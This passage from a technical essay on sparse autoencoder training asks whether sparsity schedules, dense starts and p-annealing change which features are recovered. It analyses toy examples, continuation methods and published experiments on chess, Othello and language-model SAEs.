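At s = 0.5 the route no longer matters, because a run that was following the right-hand minimum has passed the fold and fallen into the left-hand one. At s = 0.3 the route does matter. The run from s = −1 is stuck in the worse minimum, at 0.79, where the loss is about 0.02, compared with −0.57 for the minimum at −1.13. Whether continuation finds a good minimum therefore depends on where the path begins, which is why graduated non-convexity begins with a convex problem.

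A schedule can have a lasting effect on an SAE only if the loss at the final sparsity has several minima that differ in more than the order of their latents. The schedule must also lead training into some of these minima more often than a fixed sparsity would, and training must stay in the minimum it reaches until the end. A fold can remove that minimum, and noise can push training out of it. In the example at s = 0, the hump is only 0.25 higher than the minima, so random variation between training batches could push x across it.

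The example also shows that comparing dictionaries pair by pair can hide a schedule's effect. With s fixed at 0 and random starting values of x, half of all runs end at 1 and half at −1, so two such runs agree half the time. A run that starts from s = −1 always ends at 1, so it also agrees with a fixed run half the time. The schedule therefore appears to make no difference, even though it removes the effect of the seed. Comparing scheduled runs with each other would show this, since they always agree.

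The route of training can only affect which of the existing minima is reached. Dorrell derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. One consequence is that an optimal feature never activates only while another is active. When he trained dictionaries with two latents on data with two known features at various angles, those features were stable only where his conditions held. So if a desirable dictionary breaks these conditions, no schedule can end there, provided that training converges at the final sparsity setting. This matters for absorption, which involves pairs of features where one is active only when the other is. However, his analysis assumes the best possible codes, and an SAE with an imperfect encoder could settle elsewhere.

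### Why a dense solution may be nowhere near the features

A dense start helps only if the dictionary learned in the dense phase is a good starting point for the rest of training. There is serious reason to doubt that it is, because without sparsity pressure an overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct its inputs in infinitely many ways, most of them unrelated to the features it is meant to learn.

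A dictionary can reconstruct every D-dimensional input exactly if it has two latents for each of D perpendicular axes, one pointing each way. This takes 2D latents, and at most D of them are active on any input. With the standard axes, the input (1.3, 1.5) gives activations of 1.3 and 1.5. With axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), it gives activations of 1.98 and 0.14. Both reconstructions are exact, and any other rotation of the axes works just as well.

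He and colleagues start their k-annealing at k = D. At that setting, their SAEs could reconstruct every activation perfectly with randomly chosen axes, so the true features would not give a lower reconstruction error. The course of training from there depends largely on the starting weights, and a long phase like this might even make the final dictionary depend more on the seed.

The objection is weaker once there is any pressure at all. In the toy dictionary, every code of the form

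(0.175 + 0.6t, 0.8t, 1.875 − t)

with t between 0 and 1.875 reconstructs the input exactly. Its activations add up to 2.05 + 0.4t, so any positive L1 penalty, however small, favours t = 0, the code with two active latents instead of three. But when λ is small, so is the preference. At λ = 0.01, the best and the worst of these codes differ in loss by only 0.0075. A penalty ramp therefore begins to favour sparse solutions immediately after the first step, but it may take a long time before this has much influence on the weights.

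Results on synthetic data suggest that moderate density already makes a difference. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. By default each feature is active on 1% of inputs, so about ten are active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it:

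| k | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| 32 | 100% |
| 64 | 93.9% |
| 128 | 86.7% |

These runs kept k constant, so they indicate what a dense phase would produce if it lasted long enough. At k = 128, the SAE still finds most of the features, which is much better than the worst case of random axes, but it finds fewer than at the lower k. An experiment that varies the starting L0 could test whether lowering k afterwards recovers the missing features.

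### Spurious minima in the SAE loss

Tang and colleagues also offer the most direct theory of these minima. They assume that activations are sums of true features with nonnegative strengths, and replace the reconstruction loss with a simpler one that counts only inputs with a single active feature. If each of n features is active with probability p, the two losses differ by at most n²p²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. Their theorem requires p to be no larger than 1/n. At that limit the bound is C, which is uninformative, so the simplification is safe only when features are much rarer. Their own benchmark, with n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. They acknowledge that the results rely on extreme sparsity and independent features.

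They prove that the simplified loss is *piecewise biconvex*. As long as the same features activate the same latents, the loss is convex in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed. It may not be convex in both together, and the loss surface changes when the activation pattern changes. They also prove that the simplified loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly on its own. With more latents than features, many different SAEs achieve this, including some whose latents match no feature.

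A simple example of a bad minimum has two equally important features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents under TopK with k = 1. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and latent 2 is dead, meaning that it never activates. Latent 1 responds equally to both features, so the reconstruction is always (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total, although one latent per feature would reduce it to zero. Training can't improve this solution because all the gradients are zero. One feature pulls the direction of latent 1 towards (1, 0) and the other pulls it equally towards (0, 1), so the two cancel, while latent 2 gets no gradient because it is inactive.

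To check whether a dense start could help, we can change the example slightly by giving latent 2 the encoder weights (0, 0.1) and a direction that starts at zero. At k = 1 nothing changes, because latent 2 scores only 0.1 on the second feature while latent 1 scores 1, so TopK discards latent 2. At k = 2, latent 2 is active on the second feature and starts to learn. Gradient descent then turns latent 1 towards (1, 0) and strengthens latent 2 until the reconstruction is perfect. The direction of latent 2 now contains a negative amount of the first feature, which cancels what latent 1 still adds when the second feature is present. When k is then lowered to 1, TopK keeps only latent 2 on the second feature, because it has become stronger there than latent 1. With nothing left to cancel, latent 2 turns to (0, 1), and each feature has a clean latent. If k drops too early, while latent 1 is still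 stronger on both features, the SAE gets stuck again.

The schedule can determine whether training produces a bad dictionary or a perfect one, at least in an example with two latents. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that would make such situations widespread, but it fails as stated. They claim that for any achievable pattern in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features, there is a point with positive error where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve alone. Their proof checks the encoder's gradient in only one direction. If one of the two features in the example is slightly more common than the other, the pulls on latent 1 no longer balance. Latent 1 drifts towards the more common feature, and its score on the other falls until latent 2 scores higher on that feature and takes it over. Training at k = 1 then finds both features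 too, but more slowly, and it takes longer the closer the two frequencies are.

Bad minima of this kind don't always need an exact balance. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and one counts twice as much as the other in the loss. If latent 1 has to cover both, it settles on a unit vector between them that scores 0.97 on the more important feature and 0.78 on the other. One latent can't do better than this, so latent 1 doesn't drift, and latent 2 stays unused unless it can score above 0.78. If the features overlapped only slightly, the second score would be much lower, and latent 2 could exceed it more easily. We should therefore expect the schedule to have lasting effects mainly among similar features.

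### What the recovery theorems assume

Other theoretical work proves that certain algorithms find the true dictionary. Much of the older work is about alternating minimisation, which alternates between updating the codes with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary with the codes fixed. These theorems typically assume that the true directions are nearly at right angles, that the codes are random and very sparse, and that the starting dictionary is already close to the true one. A dense start is supposed to bring the dictionary close to the true one, but because the theorems assume this closeness, they can't show whether a dense start achieves it.

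Some of these algorithms also have a schedule. They discard code entries below a threshold, and shrink the threshold as the dictionary improves. Early on, when the dictionary is inaccurate, small entries are mostly errors, and only the large ones are reliable enough to learn from. As the threshold shrinks, the algorithm keeps smaller entries too, so the codes become denser, as they do in the lasso homotopy.

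A more recent theorem covers a method closer to a dense start. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, train SAEs without a sparsity penalty and control each latent through its bias. All biases start at zero, where a latent with a random direction is active on about half of the inputs. Every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of each latent that is active more often than its target and raises the bias of each latent that is almost never active. Sparsity therefore tightens at a different pace for each latent, without a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues prove that bias adaptation recovers all the true features if certain conditions hold and the data follow their statistical model, in which each input is a sparse mixture of features with nonnegative strengths.

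This is good evidence that training can start dense and still achieve full recovery. It doesn't show that a dense start is necessary, because the theorem includes no comparison with an SAE whose biases start at their final values. The algorithm can also revive latents that have stopped activating, which an ordinary schedule can't do.

### Unfinished training can look like path dependence

Two runs can end with different dictionaries because neither has reached a minimum. In the one-latent lasso at the start of this section, the dense-start run is still above 0.8 shortly after λ reaches its final value, and the fixed run may still be below 0.8. If both runs were stopped then, their results would differ, but not because of separate minima.

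The risk is greatest when a ramp ends late and the learning rate has already decayed, as in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of that run, so this period allows only as much movement as 10% of the run at the full rate. If a direction in the dictionary needs 10% of the run at the full rate to cover 63% of its distance to the minimum, then 37% of the distance left at the 80% mark still remains at the end. The minimum has also moved in that time because λ has risen by a quarter. If λ instead reached its final value after a 5% warm-up, with the same learning rate decay, the direction would have the equivalent of 85% of the run at the full rate to settle, and only about 0.02% of the distance would remain.

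Directions this slow probably exist and likely belong to rare features. A latent learns only when it is active, so under plain gradient descent, one that is active a hundredth as often learns about a hundred times more slowly. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that when a decoder is trained with the codes held fixed, the ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the most common feature's frequency to the rarest's. If there are 16,384 features and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, this lower bound is 16,384. Adam, the optimiser that many SAE recipes use, adjusts the step size for each weight and reduces the bound to 128 in an idealised version of this problem. Vafaii and colleagues did not study sparsity schedules, but their result suggests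 that the latents for rare features will be the last to adjust after a change in λ or k, and that a difference confined to those latents is a likely sign of unfinished training.

A decoder direction that stops moving early in training has not necessarily settled near a minimum. The directions that hardly changed in McDougall and colleagues' multi-layer coder may have been near a minimum throughout, or the optimizer's steps may have become too small to move them elsewhere.

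An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by training both SAEs further at the final sparsity, with the learning rate raised again. If the dictionaries grow more alike, at least part of the difference came from unfinished training. If they remain as different as before, even among the rare latents, the schedule probably led them to different minima. Both kinds of difference affect anyone who has to use the dictionary as it is, but longer training would remove only the kind caused by unfinished training.

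## Does moving from an easy penalty to a hard one find better features?

A schedule can change the shape of the penalty as well as its strength. The L1 penalty is relatively easy to optimise but makes activations too small. A penalty closer to a count of active latents shrinks activations less but adds local minima. P-annealing gradually turns the L1 penalty into this harder one. This is a form of continuation, which means starting with an easy problem and making it harder.

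### Following a minimum as the problem changes

Blake and Zisserman, who worked on computer vision, named this approach graduated non-convexity in 1987. The method replaces a loss that has many local minima with a smoother version that has only one, finds that minimum, and then follows it while removing the smoothing in stages.

The one-variable loss from the previous section shows how this can help. With s = 0.1 it is

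E(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x

and it has a good minimum at x ≈ −1.05, where the loss is −0.35, and a worse one at x ≈ 0.95, where the loss is −0.15. Gradient descent from any point to the right of about 0.1 ends in the worse one. To smooth the loss, we can replace its value at x with its average over all points within a distance δ of x. Apart from a constant, this gives

x⁴/4 − (1 − δ²)x²/2 + 0.1x

At δ = 1 the middle term disappears, and the only minimum is at x ≈ −0.46. As δ shrinks, this minimum moves to −0.93 at δ = 0.5 and to −1.05 at δ = 0. Every run now ends in the better minimum, whatever its starting point.

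*On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) proves that the method works under two conditions. The first is that whenever δ halves, the minimum of the smoothed loss moves by no more than δ/2. The second is that the smoothed loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount σ everywhere within 3δ of its minimum. Together, they ensure that the solution at one stage is a good starting point for the next. The paper's algorithm halves δ at each stage and estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss by taking ordinary gradients at randomly shifted points. With high probability, it gets within ε of the lowest possible loss in roughly 1/(σ²ε²) steps.

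The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The method succeeds in the example above even though the second condition fails, because the smoothed loss at δ = 0.5 still curves downwards near x = 0. Mobahi and Fisher had analysed a more general setting earlier in 2015. According to Hazan and colleagues, they assumed that the smoothed losses can be computed and optimised, and their analysis guarantees only a fixed precision that depends on the problem.

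Tracking fails when the best minimum is narrow. Suppose a loss is zero everywhere except in two flat-bottomed wells that are far apart. The first is 2 units wide and 1 deep, and the second is 0.2 wide and 3 deep. Averaging over a window of length 2 gives −1 at the centre of the wide well but only −0.3 at the narrow one, so the smoothed minimum is in the wide well. Once the window is shorter than 0.6, the smoothed minimum jumps to the narrow well, but the run stays in the wide one and finishes with a loss of −1 instead of −3. The first condition of Hazan and colleagues rules out such jumps.

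Optimization can also fail if the smoothing shrinks too much at each stage. *Stochastic Variance Reduction Gradient for a Non-convex Problem Using Graduated Optimization* (2017) gives an example with one global and three local minima, in which such a run may not reach the global minimum. It recommends multiplying the smoothing by a factor such as 0.9 each time.

None of these guarantees covers p-annealing. It starts with a convex penalty, but the training problem is still nonconvex because an SAE learns its encoder and decoder together. P-annealing changes only the penalty, so any bad minima caused by the reconstruction error are there from the start.

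### Annealing can decide which clusters form

Deterministic annealing, which Rose reviewed in 1998, applies the same idea to clustering. Each data point belongs partly to every cluster, with a weight proportional to exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance from the cluster's centre and T is a temperature that falls during the run. At high T the weights are almost equal, so all the centres sit together at the mean of the data. They stay there until T falls to a critical value, equal to twice the variance of the data along its widest direction, and then split along that direction. Further splits can follow at lower critical temperatures.

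Ordinary k-means with two centres can end in either of two arrangements on the points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), depending on where it starts. The best arrangement has one centre on the left and one on the right, with an average squared distance of 1 from each point to its centre. The other has one centre at the top and one at the bottom, with an average of 4, and is stable because every point is already closest to its own centre. The variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so under annealing, as the temperature T falls, the centres split horizontally at T = 8, before a vertical split would be possible at T = 2. An annealed run therefore ends with the left-right solution.

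The route clearly determines the result here, and annealing improves the loss. But annealing favours whichever difference has the most variance. If the vertical position were the meaningful property and the horizontal position were noise, annealing would find the wrong clusters more reliably than k-means does. An SAE schedule could have the same limitation, because a lower training loss doesn't guarantee truer features.

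### A non-convex penalty does not always make the route matter

A counterargument comes from sparse regression, where the dictionary is known. *Regularized M-estimators with Nonconvexity* (Loh and Wainwright, 2015) studies penalties that reduce shrinkage by levelling off for large coefficients. It proves that, under certain conditions, every stationary point (where the slope is zero) is close to the true coefficients. The main condition is that, along sparse directions, the error curves upwards strongly enough to outweigh the penalty's downward curvature. There may still be several local minima, but all of them are close to the true coefficients, so it matters little which one a run finds.

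This result doesn't extend to the penalty in p-annealing. Loh and Wainwright require a penalty whose slope and downward curvature are limited near zero, but zᵖ with p below 1 becomes infinitely steep there. An activation of zero is therefore always a local minimum, no matter how useful the latent would be.

We can see this by changing the penalty in the one-latent example from the previous section. With an ideal activation of 1, λ = 0.2 and p = 0.2, the loss is

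½(1 − z)² + 0.2z^0.2

With p = 0.2, the loss has two minima, one at z = 0 with a loss of 0.5 and one at z ≈ 0.96 with a loss of 0.20. The boundary between them is at z ≈ 0.018, so a run that starts at 0.01 falls to zero. With p = 1, the same run would rise to 0.8, and if p then fell slowly to 0.2, it would continue to 0.96. In this case, starting with the easy penalty keeps a useful latent from falling to zero.

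Annealing can also keep a latent active when turning it off would give a lower final loss. If the ideal activation is 0.5, the annealed run's activation goes from 0.3 at p = 1 to 0.42 at p = 0.2, where the loss is 0.171. Turning the latent off would reduce the loss to 0.125, but the annealed run can't get there because it would have to pass through a region of higher loss. So the schedule can affect the result under this penalty, but annealing doesn't always lead to the lower loss.

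### How p-annealing works

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced p-annealing in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The penalty on a code with activations f₁, f₂, …, fₘ is

λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + fₘᵖ)

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches zero, every positive activation contributes almost exactly 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. Two codes with the same total activation show the difference:

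| Code | Sum at p = 1 | Sum at p = 0.2 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.15 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 3.48 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both codes. At p = 0.2, the penalty on the second is three times that on the first, which favors concentrating the activation in fewer latents. The slope of the penalty is the same for all positive activations at p = 1, but at p = 0.2 it is about 70 times as steep for an activation of 0.01 as for an activation of 2. Weak activations therefore tend to disappear, while strong ones shrink less.

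Karvonen and colleagues keep p at 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then lower it linearly to 0.2 at the last step. With 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, a run has about 36,600 steps, so p is below 0.5 for only about the last 27% of training. As with Anthropic's full-length ramp for λ, the SAE has no time to settle under the final penalty.

Changing p alone would also change the size of the penalty. Ten activations of 0.1 add up to 1 at p = 1, but their sum is 6.3 at p = 0.2. To compensate, each time p changes, the algorithm multiplies λ by

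(sum of fᵖ over recent batches with the old p) / (the same sum with the new p)

If the codes in the example stayed the same throughout, λ would end at about a sixth of its original value. The purpose is to change the shape of the penalty without a sudden change in its strength.

The rule keeps the penalty's value constant each time p changes, but it doesn't keep the pressure to shrink activations constant. If all activations shrink by 1%, the penalty falls by about 1% at p = 1 but by only 0.2% at p = 0.2. By the end of training, the same shrinkage therefore lowers a penalty of the same size by only a fifth as much. This alone should reduce shrinkage.

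Karvonen and colleagues also tried leaving λ constant. This made the penalty "far too weak" early in training, and the result was worse than with a constant p from the beginning. These runs were close to a dense start, since the pressure towards sparsity was much weaker early than late, so they are slight evidence against the idea that a loose early phase helps in itself. But the paper gives no figures for them and doesn't say which constant p did better. A penalty that is far too weak may also do harm where a moderately weak one would not.

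### The chess and Othello experiments

Karvonen and colleagues chose two models that have a partial list of known true features, which ordinary language models lack. One was trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games, and the other in 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier researchers had found that simple classifiers called linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

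The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game on the activations after the sixth of eight layers. The activations had 512 dimensions and the dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 latents. They trained both standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. A Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. This reduces shrinkage but takes 50% more computation on each pass through the SAE.

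The team then checked the latents against properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess there are 768 such properties, one for each combination of the 64 squares and 12 piece types. A second set for chess covers strategic facts, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin.

*Coverage* measures how well single latents match single properties. Each property's score is the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves in predicting it, and coverage is the average of these scores. F1 combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the property is present).

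*Board reconstruction* measures how much of the board can be worked out from all the latents together. The researchers use 1,000 games to find latents that predict a property with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property is present whenever any of its latents is active and compute the F1 score for the resulting board.

Coverage and reconstruction can give different results. Suppose a latent is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and these are 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. Its precision for the knight is 100%, but its recall is 30%, so its F1 score is only 0.46. It adds little to coverage but is still useful for reconstruction. Absorption should therefore lower coverage more than reconstruction, because a general latent with gaps loses recall, while the specific latents that fill the gaps still indicate the property.

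The best SAEs reached a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction score of 0.85 for chess pieces, and 0.52 and 0.95 for Othello discs. Linear probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on all four measures. On a chess model with random weights, the best SAE reached 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction, so the scores depend on what the model has learned.

Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had better coverage and a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs trained without annealing, and they used less compute. In chess, though, Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts moves when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

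Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the number γ by which to divide every reconstruction to bring the reconstructions as close as possible to the original activations. A γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. Shrinkage was mild in chess, with γ around 0.98, and larger in Othello, at around 0.80. P-annealing and Gated SAEs reduced shrinkage by similar amounts compared with the standard SAE.

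### Is it the annealing or the final penalty?

In this comparison, one group of standard SAEs trained with p = 1 throughout, while the other changed p during training and finished with a different penalty. The better results could come from changing p, from its final value, or from both. Separating these explanations would require a run with p fixed at 0.2.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against starting at a low p because it makes training more likely to get stuck in local optima, "which we have observed in initial experiments". The one-latent example above makes this plausible, but they report no scores for such runs. However, in their list of contributions they credit Wright with initial experiments that showed benefits of training with p below 1, after which he and two colleagues proposed p-annealing. So a low p probably helps to some extent without annealing.

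The final penalty explains the reduction in shrinkage better than it explains the other results, because a low p puts less pressure on strong activations however training reaches it. The shape of a penalty can also affect how clearly an SAE separates active latents from inactive ones. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) reports a clear separation with a non-convex, logarithm-based penalty and none with L1. The schedule could more plausibly explain the higher coverage, since coverage depends on which properties the latents have learned to detect.

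The published results show that p-annealing is better than constant L1 on these games, which is useful to anyone choosing a training recipe. They don't show whether the improvement comes from the annealing itself or only from using a lower p. An experiment could test this by comparing p-annealing with p fixed at 0.2, at equal L0 and with several seeds. A third group could train longer at p = 0.2 after the annealing, to check whether the annealed models had finished training.

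*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) later compared some of the same SAEs. It tried to detect illegal Othello moves from the distance that the model's activations travel between one move and the next, measured in the codes of eight types of SAE, with one SAE of each type and L0 between 184 and 260. The Gated SAE without annealing did best, scoring an illegal move higher than a legal one about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the raw activations. Adding p-annealing to a Gated SAE therefore brought no improvement on this task. This is weak evidence, because there was only one SAE of each type and L0 was only roughly equal, but it suggests that p-annealing's advantage over constant L1 may not carry over to SAEs that already avoid shrinkage in another way.

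### P-annealing on language models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested p-annealing on ordinary language models in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations. They trained seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each type covered a range of L0 values, so readers can compare scores at similar sparsity even though the penalty-based types did not hit their L0 targets exactly. The main results are for the largest dictionaries on Gemma.

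P-annealing did well on absorption, which the benchmark measures with latents for the first letter of a word. It consistently beat Gated SAEs, and both beat the ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. This is unexpected, because lowering p makes the penalty favor absorption more. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular unit directions and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 at any p. A single latent that combines the directions needs an activation of √2, which gives a penalty of 1.41 at p = 1 and 1.07 at p = 0.2. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty by 29% under L1 and by 46% at the end of p-annealing.

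There are at least two possible explanations. SAEs with the same L0 may be under very different pressure to use fewer activations, because their values of λ differ. Or the early phase at p = 1 may establish separate latents that survive the later change. The second would be an effect of moving from an easy penalty to a hard one, but the benchmark has no SAE with a fixed low p, so it can't distinguish the two. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, did not examine absorption, so the reliability of this score is also less certain than that of some other measures.

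P-annealing scored well on absorption but reconstructed comparatively poorly. Below an L0 of 100, it ranked sixth of the seven SAE types on loss recovered, ahead of only the ReLU SAE. Between 100 and 500, most types did about equally well, but p-annealing and ReLU SAEs remained behind. P-annealing matched Gated SAEs on board games but did worse than them on loss recovered on Gemma.

Probing did not clearly favor any type of SAE. This test picks the single latent that best predicts a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. All types scored within a narrow range, and the best scores came from ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents. If p-annealing finds features that match human concepts better, the effect is too small for this test to detect.

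The ReLU baseline in SAEBench also used a schedule. Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs that had a sparsity penalty with a warm-up of 5,000 steps, about 2% of training. The comparison is therefore between a short warm-up alone and a warm-up followed by a change in p.

The paper doesn't give the number of dead latents for each type, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) provide some figures in *Aligned Training*. They trained p-annealed SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, using three seeds, and about 27% of the latents died. They put the share at about 20% for standard ReLU SAEs of this size. This isn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that annealing kills latents. It does make it unlikely that p-annealing is a good way to keep them alive, especially since these runs also had a penalty warm-up that lasted about a fifth of training. When Brzozowski and Chung added a constraint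 that keeps each latent's encoder and decoder directions aligned, almost no latents died under p-annealing, so the deaths are not an unavoidable result of the penalty.

If annealing reliably guided training to the same good minimum, as it does in the clustering example, p-annealed dictionaries trained from different seeds should agree unusually well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement for seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. TopK and BatchTopK, which have no penalty to anneal, agreed best. For TopK, the average cosine similarity of matched latents was about 0.80. P-annealed SAEs agreed less than both, even though the researchers tuned each type for the highest agreement. The types differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of annealing, but the results give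 no sign that annealing leads to the same minimum more reliably than other methods do.

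## Does the starting sparsity change which features are recovered?

None of the experiments on p-annealing varied the starting L0 while holding the final L0 constant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this on synthetic data, where they could check the result against the true features. Their SAE recovered the features after starting with too many active latents, but not after starting with too few. What an SAE learns when its L0 is wrong throughout training helps explain this difference.

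### Too few active latents lead to mixing

Their main toy model has 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. Each input contains 11 features on average, a number they call the true L0. The most common feature is about seven times as frequent as the rarest, and a random correlation matrix determines which features tend to appear together. The SAEs use BatchTopK, and each trains for 30,000 steps on batches of 500, a total of 15 million inputs.

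With L0 fixed at 11, the SAE learns the features exactly. At 18 it still learns many of them, but other latents mix several features. At 5 every latent is a mixture, and the latents for the most common features are the worst.

At L0 = 5, an SAE can reach a lower loss by mixing features than by representing them correctly, so minimising the loss leads it away from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct directions, allowed it five active latents per input on average, and measured its squared error on 100,000 inputs. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed directions.

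An example with two features shows where the lower error comes from. Suppose features A and B are at right angles, only one latent may be active, and an input contains A with strength 1 and B with strength 0.8. The correct latent for A reproduces A and misses B, so the squared error is 0.64. If we tilt the latent's direction slightly towards B, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) rescaled to length one, the error falls to about 0.49. On inputs that contain only A, the same tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if B is present on more than about 6% of the inputs where the latent is active. Halving the tilt roughly halves that percentage, so some small tilt lowers the average error even if A and B rarely appear together.

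Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an SAE initialized at the correct dictionary would stay there. They used a smaller model with five features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated among themselves. They trained the SAE at L0 = 1.8, so each batch of 500 inputs contained about 1,000 active features but the SAE could keep only 900. The SAE moved away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature but no components of one another's features. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

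This is strong evidence that the mixing comes from the loss and not from a bad starting point. The paper also proves a theorem about TopK SAEs without biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. If the quota sometimes excludes a feature that is present while keeping another, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, because a small tilt like the one above lowers the error.

The theorem doesn't quite match the experiment, because it implies that any two features that compete for a place will mix with a positive sign, whether or not they are correlated. A remark after the proof gives anticorrelated features a negative sign, but the relevant quantity is a product of two positive strengths, so it can't be negative. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the mismatch. A bias can add the average amount of an excluded feature to every reconstruction. Tilting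 a latent towards that feature then helps only if the feature is more common than usual when the latent is active, and tilting away helps if it is less common. This would account for all three results in the small model.

A TopK SAE may need a k well above the average number of features per input to avoid mixing, because k limits each input separately. With k = 11, it would exclude three features from an input that has 14. BatchTopK sets the limit across the whole batch, so at the true L0 an input with 14 features can use activations that an input with eight leaves unused.

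### Starting too dense and starting too sparse

To test this directly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso returned to the model with 50 features and trained two SAEs, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. In both, L0 changed linearly to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000.

| L0 during training | Dictionary at the end |
|---|---|
| 5 throughout | Every latent mixes features |
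| 18 throughout | Many latents correct, others mixed |
| 11 throughout | Correct |
| From 20 to 11 | Correct |
| From 2 to 11 | Many latents still wrong |

The last two SAEs trained for the same number of steps at the same final L0, yet their dictionaries differ. This is a clear example of path dependence, the possibility raised by the one-variable loss with two minima.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the asymmetry to which dictionaries have low loss in each phase. When L0 is too low, a mixed dictionary has a lower error than the correct one, so gradient descent moves towards mixing and settles there. When L0 is too high, the SAE has more active latents than it needs, and several slightly wrong dictionaries reconstruct the inputs about as well as the correct one. As L0 falls towards 11, only the correct dictionary stays accurate, so training can still move to it.

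This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A dictionary that minimises the loss at L0 = 2 need not be a minimum at L0 = 11, where the correct dictionary has lower error, so something else must keep the latents mixed after the pressure that mixed them has gone. The latents may have come to depend on one another. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, which reports earlier experiments on the same effect, describes an SAE that had no latent for one common feature alone and spread that feature across all its other latents. If only one of those latents dropped its share of the common feature, reconstruction would get worse, even at the correct L0. The SAE would first need a latent for the common feature, and there is little pressure to learn one while the other latents already cover it.

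Alternatively, the sparse start may have needed more time. Its L0 was below 5 for about the first 8,300 steps, and it had only 5,000 steps at L0 = 11. The learning rate was constant, so a shrinking step size did not freeze the wrong latents in place. The same 5,000 steps were enough for the dense start, but it may have had much less to correct. Training the sparse start for another 50,000 steps at L0 = 11 would show whether it was stuck or needed more time.

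The third and fourth rows of the table give the most important comparison between a dense start and fixed sparsity. In this toy model, the dense start makes no difference to which features are recovered, at least in the runs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show, because training with L0 fixed at 11 already recovers all of them. The experiment does support a warning against letting L0 fall below its correct value early in training. Both a dense start and fixed sparsity under BatchTopK avoid this.

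With a constant penalty coefficient λ, L0 can vary during training. Early on, when the directions are still poor, an active latent reduces the error by less than it will later. The penalty could therefore turn off too many latents before they become useful, and L0 would then drop below its final value before recovering. If this causes lasting damage, a penalty ramp could prevent it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their transition test only with BatchTopK, where such a dip can't occur.

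The dense start in this test was also mild. L0 began at less than twice the target, whereas He and colleagues began k-annealing at about 80 times their target. The toy data also has only 50 features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles to each other. This leaves much less room for the arbitrary reconstructions that an overcomplete dictionary allows in a dense phase.

### When the target itself is too low

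The transition test assumes that the final L0 is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think it is too low in most public SAEs. They estimate that an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b should have an L0 of about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed, across several models, have an L0 below 100.

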